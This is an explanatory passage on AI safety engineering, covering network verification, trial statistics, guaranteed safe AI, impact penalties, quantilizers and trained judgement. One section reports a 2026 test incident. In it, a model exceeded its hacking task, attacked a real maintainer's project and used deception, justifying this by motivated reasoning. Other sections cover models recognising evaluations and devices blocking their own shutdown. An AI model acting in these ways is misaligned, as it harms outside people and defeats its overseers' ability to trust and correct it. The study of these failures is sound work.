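The engineer wants to prove that the flow never exceeds 2.5 litres a minute for distances from 0 to 20 metres. The verifier passes the range of inputs through each layer in turn. Here a lies between 0 and 4, and b between 0 and 2, so the flow can't exceed 4 − 0 = 4. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It combines the largest a with the smallest b, but a is largest at 20 metres and b is smallest only up to 10 metres.

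The remedy is to split the region and calculate again.

| Distance (m) | a | b | Bounds on the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 4 |
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 10 to 20 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
| 10 to 12.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 12.5 to 15 | 2.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 15 to 17.5 | 3 to 3.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 17.5 to 20 | 3.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

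Splitting the region in half is enough to prove the property for the nearer half, but the farther half has to be divided into four pieces. The flow cannot exceed 2.5 litres a minute in any piece, so the property holds for all distances in the region, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

A better method keeps the formulas as well as the ranges. Beyond 10 metres, both units pass their numbers on unchanged, so the flow is 0.2d − (0.2d − 2), which is always 2. The verifier therefore doesn't need to split the farther half again. If the engineer had asked for a maximum of 1.8 litres, the verifier could have returned 10 metres as a counterexample.

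Proving how a neural network will behave is difficult because each ReLU either passes its number on or blocks it, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. With 300 ReLUs, the maximum is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### The ACAS Xu networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks of that size from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It uses the positions, courses and speeds of two aircraft to advise one of them that it is clear of conflict or should turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Engineers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters,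 but a network can still give wrong advice in situations between those tested.

Reluplex extends a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It leaves open whether each ReLU passes or blocks its input, and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others.

Researchers proved for 42 networks that, in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict". Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the attempts for the other four timed out. The researchers also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, and they planned to correct this fault by retraining.

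Another property failed on 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample can therefore mean that the engineers specified the wrong property, as it did here.

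Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one network at five inputs. At one input, they proved that changes of up to 0.025 never altered the network's advice, but they found a change within 0.05 that did. At another, they proved the same for changes of up to 0.1, which took four hours. A certificate therefore applies only to a particular input, and the network may be much less robust at another. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks.

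These proofs cover only the advice. They do not establish that an aircraft following it will miss the other one, because that also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left this to later work.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Verification has since become much faster. Eleven teams entered the 2026 verification contest in July (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026), up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with bounds that keep the formulas. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Three programs answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, for which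 the organisers allowed an average of less than two minutes each.

The largest network in the contest was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The winning program proved all 18 of the properties set for it. But it answered only 123 of 200 questions about vision transformers, a different design, although these had at most 76,000 parameters. Another program, ACT, answered all 200. On a set of traffic-sign networks with up to 1.7 million parameters, no program proved any of the 45 properties, though the winner found counterexamples to 36 of them. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to what engineers can verify, because the network's design, its training and the size of the input region also matter.

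A drone's weed-recognition network has a few million parameters, which is now small enough for engineers to try to prove how it will respond to slight changes in particular pictures. Large language models have many billions of parameters, far more than any network in the contest.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report that one program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, another gave 58, and the winner gave one. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no such check when a program answers that a property holds, and in the long term they want to require proofs that other software can verify.

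### How many trials are enough

When nobody can prove what a manufacturer wants to claim, trials can still put a limit on the failure rate. Suppose the drone makes n flights and never sprays the stream. If it really fails on a fraction p of flights, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the manufacturer needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

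(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p.

To show with 95% confidence that a drone fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 test flights without a failure, or 1,000 hours of flying at twenty minutes per flight. If the drone fails once during the trials, the manufacturer needs about 4,700 flights in total to make the same claim. Showing a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million flights without a failure, or 114 years of continuous flying for a single drone.

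A self-driving car would need to cover about 3 million miles without a test driver stepping in to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that after one million such miles the rate is probably below that level, but a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure.

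The formula also holds only if the trials are independent and representative. If the manufacturer makes all 3,000 flights over one field in a dry fortnight, it learns hardly anything about how the device performs over wet fields with ponds. The device itself can also change the conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

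Random trials are even weaker against people who look for failures on purpose. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. This matters more for a shopping agent that reads strangers' web pages than for a drone flying over a bean field. Testers can reduce the problem by deliberately searching for inputs that cause failures and by varying conditions in simulation, but they can't be sure that an attacker won't find an input they missed.

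### Conformal prediction

Trials can also show how far to trust a device's estimates. Runtime guards need a figure for the error in the drone's estimated position, and conformal prediction can provide one without knowledge of how the estimating program works.

Suppose surveyors measure the drone's true distance from the stream on 99 flights and compare it with the drone's estimate. They rank the 99 errors by size, and the 95th smallest is 2.4 metres. If the next flight takes place under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 95% chance that it will be no more than 2.4 metres. The guard can use 2.4 metres as its margin.

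An error rate of one in twenty is too high when the drone is next to a stream. For 99.9% confidence, the surveyors would need at least 999 flights, and with exactly 999, the margin would equal the largest error they had seen.

The percentage is also an average over all flights. If one flight in ten passes under trees, a drone that exceeds the margin on half of those flights and never in the open would still stay within it on 95% of flights overall. A farmer whose stream has trees all along the bank would get much less protection than that. The manufacturer can avoid this by collecting a separate sample for flights under trees.

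Two of the verifiers in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, use the same idea. NNV's developers say this approach scales better to large networks and inputs than their exact methods do, but provides only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues think that the most capable and dangerous AI systems will need more than trials. They propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three components:

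- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The evidence may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing.

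For the spraying drone, the world model might include a range of 1% to 5% for the share of spray that drifts into the stream, with no assumption about where in that range the true figure lies. The specification might be that the chance of more than 0.3 litres reaching the stream in a season must be no higher than 1 in 10,000. The verifier would then check each week's flight plan against both. Unlike a proof about the network alone, this check covers what happens outside the drone, which is what the neighbour cares about.

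Dalrymple and colleagues use bridge building to show what theory can add to experience. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper understanding of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, a model that only puts the temperature below 50 degrees is correct on both cold and warm days, and may be enough for a safety proof. The proof need only cover a short period if a simpler controller can take over afterwards. And because the assumptions are written down, people who do not trust each other can check them. She thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains, which engineers understand well.

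### Effects that resist specification

Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model or the specification for the harms that matter most. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Social effects are even harder to formalize. A drone's designers can measure litres of pesticide, but they would struggle to define when a photograph of a garden invades someone's privacy, and they will not anticipate some indirect effects.

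The two sides disagree most clearly about machines that make DNA. Supporters want such machines to refuse any sequence without a proof that it is safe. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann replies that it would be enough to refuse every sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell, even if this blocked some useful gene therapies. This makes the problem much smaller because nobody would have to predict how ill a virus would make someone. But it would still require reliable models of how a great many proteins interact, and it would not catch a poison that harms people without infecting them.

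Steve Omohundro, who also worked on the proposal, answers that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones. For DNA, he suggests that a safety board approve a list of sequences and that the machine make nothing else. This is a list of permitted actions with a proof that the machine obeys it. The approach is practical, but the board still has to answer the hard question of what is harmful.

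Young raises a more theoretical objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits. One is that even simple forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. That alone is not decisive, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet the winner of the 2026 competition answered 94% of the questions.

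One critic who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape complains that its supporters discuss closed, well-understood settings when they defend its feasibility, but the dangers of general AI when they defend its importance. The complaint has some force, since Ammann herself concedes that the approach suits neither chatbots nor problems that depend on what individual people do. The method looks well suited to keeping pesticide out of a stream but poorly suited to protecting the neighbour's privacy. The same critic asks why anyone would monitor a system that comes with a guarantee. The reason is that the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can show that the model is wrong. But "guaranteed" is a misleading name for a promise that depends on the model being right.

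### ARIA's programme and the price of a proof

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has committed £59 million to developing these ideas. Its programme, which began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director, was meant to show AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

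The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled plans to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the purpose because he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to software tools for modelling and proof instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, and Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the programme's revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

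ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. The change also moves the programme to an area where the critics' objection is weakest, because engineers can list every form of data a firewall might receive, but not every gust or neighbour a drone might encounter. Existing projects on physical systems are continuing, but the programme will provide less evidence about devices like the drone than originally planned.

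It is not yet fully clear whether AI has made verification cheaper. Engineers showed years ago that they could prove important software secure, but the work was slow and expensive. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use.

There is better evidence that AI has made verifiers easier to build. A two-person team had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, over two months. Vibecheck answered 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and incurred no penalties for wrong answers.

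AI-written proofs also have an advantage over other AI-written work: a small, trusted program can check them, however unreliable their author is. But the checker can't determine whether the specification is the right one. Under Ammann's plan, people would therefore shift their attention to specifications and assumptions. For the drone, an AI might prove in minutes that a flight plan respects the 5% drift figure, but somebody would still have to measure the drift in the field.

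### Testing after release

A proof or a clean test record applies only to the version of the device that was verified or tested, under the conditions at the time. If the manufacturer replaces the drone's weed-recognition network every month, it can use a verifier to check the same properties each time in minutes or hours of computing, but it can't repeat 1,000 hours of test flights every month.

Engineers can install the new network on spraying drones already in use and compare its outputs with the old network's over thousands of ordinary flights, while the old network stays in control. This misses some mistakes, because the old network controls where the drone goes, and the new one might steer it into situations that never occur in the comparison.

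Conditions can change even if the software stays the same. Suppose surveyors check 100 later flights and find that the position error exceeds 2.4 metres on 12 of them, when about 5 were expected. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so the manufacturer should widen the guard's margin while it looks for the cause.

Rare failures show up only across many devices. If a drone's failure rate rose from 1 in 10,000 flights to 1 in 1,000, a farmer who makes 10 flights a day would wait 100 days on average for a failure, and might well put it down to chance. A manufacturer with records from 500 such farms would see failures rise from one every two days to five a day. But the manufacturer has those records only if farmers report failures or the drones record them, and by then some pesticide is already in the water. Chassang and colleagues' demand for testing after sale is therefore no reason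 to test less beforehand.

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal includes an option to approve a system for a limited period. If nobody has verified it again by the end of that period, it shuts down or switches to a safe mode. A drone's approval might last one season, for example, after which the manufacturer would need new evidence before it could use its drones again.

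## Devices that weigh their own effects

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on someone deciding in advance which outputs are harmful. If a beekeeper puts a hive behind the hedge the day before a flight, no map, budget or proof will account for it. Some researchers therefore want to build restraint into the device as well as place limits around it. The device would either prefer outputs that change little or judge for itself which changes matter.

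### The side-effect problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room. If its designers reward it only for moving the box, and a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designers could deduct points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. A reward that covers only one aspect of the surroundings in effect gives the others no value, so the robot may cause a major disruption for even a tiny gain in its task.

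Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to look for a general remedy for side effects. Side effects are likely to be bad on average, because they disturb conditions that may reflect what people want. They are also similar across tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. A device might therefore do less harm by avoiding unnecessary change, even if it has no information about why a particular change is bad. This argument is more convincing in an office than in a field, where existing conditions include unwanted thistles.

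Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from more powerful systems. An AI with the goal of filtering spam could achieve it by shutting down the internet. They propose giving the AI the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts. They cap u at a level that the AI can come close to without much difficulty, but put no cap on R, so that success cannot compensate for a very large impact.

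R is hard to define because anything the AI does changes the world a little, if only the positions of atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the likely future if the AI runs with the likely future if nobody had managed to switch it on. They suggest, among other things, describing both futures by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly gain great power without changing the likely values of some of them.

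The penalty, R, is not meant to count consequences that nobody could predict. If an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and the voter's mood then decides an election, the effect is large, but making breakfast is still not a high-impact action. Leaving out chance effects keeps the penalty from ruling out every action, but it also means that harm the AI fails to predict adds nothing to R.

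### Penalising lost options

Later researchers looked for a measure that was simpler to compute, and settled on what the device would still be able to do after it acted. Breaking a vase rules out every later state of the room in which the vase is whole, while moving a chair rules out almost none.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this into a measure called relative reachability. It is the average loss, over all N possible states, in how easily the device can reach each state s:

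d = (1/N) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0).

Here R(x; s) ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 if the device cannot get from x to s. The baseline is the state used for comparison, for example the state that would have resulted if the device had done nothing.

Suppose a robot can stand in 10 places in a room with two vases, each whole or broken. There are 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 possible states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are whole. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only 20, so d, the fraction of states it can no longer reach, is 20/40 = 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only 10, so d = 30/40 = 0.75. A cruder measure, which records only whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum of 1 in both cases, so breaking the second vase adds no penalty.

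Relative reachability has a milder form of the same fault. In a room with many vases, each broken vase adds half as much to d as the one before, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

The device subtracts a multiple of d from its reward. The multiple has to be small enough that a robot cook will still break eggs for an omelette, but large enough that a robot carrying a box will walk round the vase.

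Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from states to goals and called it attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the device some extra goals, which serve only for measurement. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is how well the device could do at that goal if, in state s, it first took action a. The penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no action)|,

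and the device maximises

reward − λ × penalty / scale,

where the scale is the sum of the values Q_i(s, no action), and λ sets the strength of the restraint.

Suppose the drone can reach a patch of thistles by flying through a row of bean canes, which knocks some down, or by going round them, which takes longer. For each route, the table shows how well the drone could then achieve three extra goals, none of which is about damage.

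| Extra goal | No action | Through the canes | Round the canes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle an upright cane | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Photograph a bean flower | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Get back to the shed quickly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The penalty is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 for flying through the canes and 0.1 for going round. The scale is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2. If the shortcut earns a reward of 1 and the longer route 0.9, then with λ = 0.67, the value that Turner and colleagues used by default, the totals are

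through the canes: 1 − 0.67 × 0.9/2 = 0.70

round the canes: 0.9 − 0.67 × 0.1/2 = 0.87.

The drone goes round. With λ below 0.25, it would take the shortcut.

In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the extra goals were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect. They think this works because the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve others. A robot that has wrecked expensive equipment is less able to achieve a wide range of goals, probably including the one its designers intended. When λ was above 1, the device never completed its task, so designers can start with a high value and lower it until the device becomes useful.

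### Choosing what to compare with

A badly chosen baseline can give a device new incentives to do harm. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the robot's starting state, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the robot to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi could not be undone. A drone with this baseline might have an incentive to stop the neighbour from picking tomatoes.

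If the baseline is a world in which the device never acted, the robot has no reason to stop the customer eating the sushi, since the customer eats it in that world too. But the device may then undo its own good work. In another simulation, the robot earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt that was carrying it towards destruction. It then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot, and every further step with the vase intact added to the penalty. A drone that had put out a grass fire would have the same reason to relight it.

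Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step only. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If a robot places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Simulating what would follow if the device did nothing more solves this, but it requires a good model of the surroundings.

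Doing nothing can also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if it stopped steering. If that crash is the baseline, the car receives no penalty for spilling coffee inside it. Designers therefore have to use a safe fallback output as the baseline, like the one a runtime guard needs.

Attainable utility preservation can discourage a device from preventing harm. If a fire is about to destroy the beans, putting it out changes what the drone will be able to do, and the penalty counts gains and losses alike. Turner and colleagues counted both because a device that blocks its own shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes a method that penalises only negative changes. This suits a device that should come to people's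 aid, but by Turner and colleagues' argument it weakens the safeguard against the device blocking its own shutdown.

No choice of baseline helps with effects the device cannot foresee. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, regard gaps in a device's model of the world as inevitable. If the drone's model contains no bees, poisoning the hive changes none of the Q_i, so the penalty is zero.

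### Tests in small worlds

The early experiments used grids of a few squares. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a puzzle in which a careless device pushes a box into a corner and cannot get it out. Turner and colleagues used this puzzle and four others, which tested whether the device bumped into a person, disabled its off switch, undid a rescue or interfered with a moving pallet. The full version of attainable utility preservation got the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, in the form they tested, failed on the off switch and the rescue.

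However, the full version had a perfect model of each grid, and a version that learned without one also failed on the off switch. Each puzzle isolates one fault, so the puzzles are good for finding errors in a penalty's logic, but they provide little evidence about how it would work in a real field.

In 2020, Turner and others moved on to SafeLife, a set of larger, randomly generated puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Preserving the ability to pursue one random goal was enough for the device to complete its task and avoid many side effects. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says impact measures still apply only to fairly simple environments, because they require states that the device can observe, and advanced agents work in open-ended surroundings that nobody can observe completely.

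### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, restrains a device without measuring its effects. It starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the flight plans of experienced drone pilots. It ranks these by how well they serve the goal, then picks one at random from the best fraction q.

Suppose the pilots have left 1,000 plans, 20 of which would poison the stream. If poisoning the stream counts as 1 unit of harm and nothing else counts as harm, a plan picked at random has an expected harm of 20/1,000 = 0.02. With q = 0.1, the drone picks at random from the 100 fastest plans. In the worst case, all 20 harmful plans are among them, because careless flying saves time, and the expected harm is 20/100 = 0.2. A drone that always picked the fastest plan might poison the stream every time.

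In general, a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under that distribution.

This bound applies to every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. If the pilots' plans seldom harm bees, the drone's plans will harm them at most ten times as often, even if its software has no model of bees. Krakovna and colleagues point out that quantilizers help prevent side effects but do not provide a way to quantify them.

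The trusted distribution is the baseline here, and the drone inherits its faults. If most pilots spray too close to the hedge, the drone probably will too. But nothing rewards it for returning the world to an earlier state, so it has no particular incentive to undo a rescue. It also has no bias towards standing by during a fire, unless the pilots did.

The bound still allows a one-in-five chance of poisoning the stream, which is far too high. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 with q = 0.1 would require trusted plans that poison the stream no more than once in 100,000 flights. The factor of 10 also applies only if the drone makes a single choice of a whole plan. If it made ten separate choices during a flight, the factor could reach 10¹⁰, and the bound would be useless. The pilots' record is also a poor guide to the risk to a hive that arrived yesterday.

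### Penalties for software agents

Recent work has tried to apply impact penalties to agents built on language models. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects by comparing an agent's action with a null action. An action counts if it changes designated outside things, such as ledgers, databases or messages to third parties, and the agent cannot freely and immediately reverse the change. Sending an email counts, but the reasoning beforehand does not. The definition is practical, but it requires a list of the things that matter, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

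Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replace the Q_i with scores from separate overseers, which can be smaller AI models. They also adjust λ while the agent runs:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α),

where α is the rate of harm that people are willing to accept and η sets the size of each adjustment. With η and α both at 0.1, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. The restraint therefore stays level when one step in ten does harm.

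Overman and Bayati tried this on text adventure games whose choices carry ethical labels. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, an unrestrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average score of 54.0. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9% and the score to 49.0. A target of 5% produced a rate of 6.2% and a score of 39.5, not far above the 35.0 of an agent that always chose the least harmful option.

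The method needs a harmless default action and a reliable measure of each loss. Because λ rises only after something has gone wrong, Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for very rare catastrophes. It could help a shopping agent annoy fewer suppliers, but it would be a poor way to teach a drone not to poison streams.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among agents that do one another favours, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the harm rate among trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Feedback about errors caused by earlier changes seemed to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

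Another option is to train agents on examples of actions they must not take. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of doing this with small agents, and notes that researchers have studied unrequested changes by language-model agents mostly in evaluations. When it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained agents learned to ask.

### Trained judgement

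It is also hard for measures of impact to capture how important a change is. Deleting a duplicate file and deleting a family's only photograph of a grandparent may be equally irreversible and look much the same in a database. A model that accounts for what photographs mean to people could distinguish the two deletions.

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, generally favours cultivating good values and judgement over imposing strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it keeps. The main reason it gives is that rules do not cover every situation. A model that understood the considerations behind a rule could work out the rule for itself, and could also act well where no rule applies. For example, a drone that took account of what pesticide does to bees, and what bees are worth to a beekeeper, would not need a rule about hives.

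Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from following a rule when doing so does not serve the rule's purpose. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does the person no good, may come to protect itself at the user's expense in other situations too. But Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get around, so it keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes cases.

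The case for judgement depends on the assumption that a model which can recognise harm will also avoid it. An incident in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to test that assumption.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident study

During a test of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and targeted real people outside the test. It tried to get harmful code into a software project and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, with its usual safeguards against hacking turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

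The model had described its target as simulated. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the task in a simulation and editing the model's summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

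After about four edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the edits did not lower the attack rate when it resumed the task, and even with all 16 it attacked in every sample. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The prohibition reduced attacks far more than the evidence did, which supports keeping firm rules alongside judgement. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

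Järviniemi and colleagues think the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often gave invalid reasons for believing that the maintainer was not real. For example, it inferred from a configuration file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the behaviour to motivated reasoning, as well as to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which closely resembles the problem that Amodei and colleagues described ten years earlier.

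The same bias could defeat an impact penalty. If a device estimates its own effects and the estimate shifts towards whatever lets the task continue, the penalty shrinks when it is most needed. Overman and Bayati's separate overseers offer some protection, provided they do not share the bias.

To see how widespread the conduct was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, so this is weak evidence of restraint. The experiments covered only hacking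 challenges, where simulated targets are common, and do not show how often models would do comparable harm in other work.

Newer Claude models did better. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, and their reasoning more often cited harm or the limits of the task. But they also stated much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 had raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from recognising the test.

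Under the constitution, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it is being observed, but outsiders have little evidence of whether it does. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

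## The case for leaving a device enough options

Most of the methods described so far make a device safer by removing outputs or discouraging their use. But a device may need one of those outputs when something goes wrong. Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the minimum number of responses a device needs to keep its results steady as conditions change.

### Ashby's game

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby derives the law from a game between two players, D (the disturbance) and R (the regulator, which tries to keep things steady). D picks a row of the table below. R sees the row, then picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

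| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always get a by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and it can force b or c just as reliably. Without column γ, R can still get a in the first two rows, but the third offers only c or b, so D's three moves lead to at least two different outcomes. With only column α, R has no influence, and D's three moves produce three outcomes.

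The law depends on the fact that no column of this table contains the same letter twice. If R always makes the same move, every change by D therefore changes the outcome. In a table with c columns, each outcome can result from at most c of D's moves, so if D has r moves, at least r/c different outcomes must occur.

Suppose gusts push the drone sideways by a whole number of centimetres from 0 to 63, and the drone has eight possible corrections of 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56 centimetres. Two different gusts followed by the same correction leave it in different places, so the condition holds. Across the 64 possible gusts, the drone will therefore end up in at least 64/8 = 8 different positions, however good its software is. It can reach this minimum by always making the largest correction that does not overshoot, which leaves it between 0 and 7 centimetres off course.

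In bits, division becomes subtraction. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes,

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R = 6 − 3 = 3 bits.

*Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) restates the law for AI engineers. It gives the minimum as max(V_D − V_R, 0), since variety cannot be negative. A drone with 64 suitable corrections could hold a single position exactly, and adding a 65th would not lower the minimum further.

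R also needs information about what D has done, because extra outputs are useless without a way to determine when to use them. If the drone's wind sensor can distinguish only strong gusts from weak ones, the drone can use at most two of its eight corrections, one for each reading, and at least 32 positions remain. As Ashby puts it, a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

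### What the law means for the people in charge

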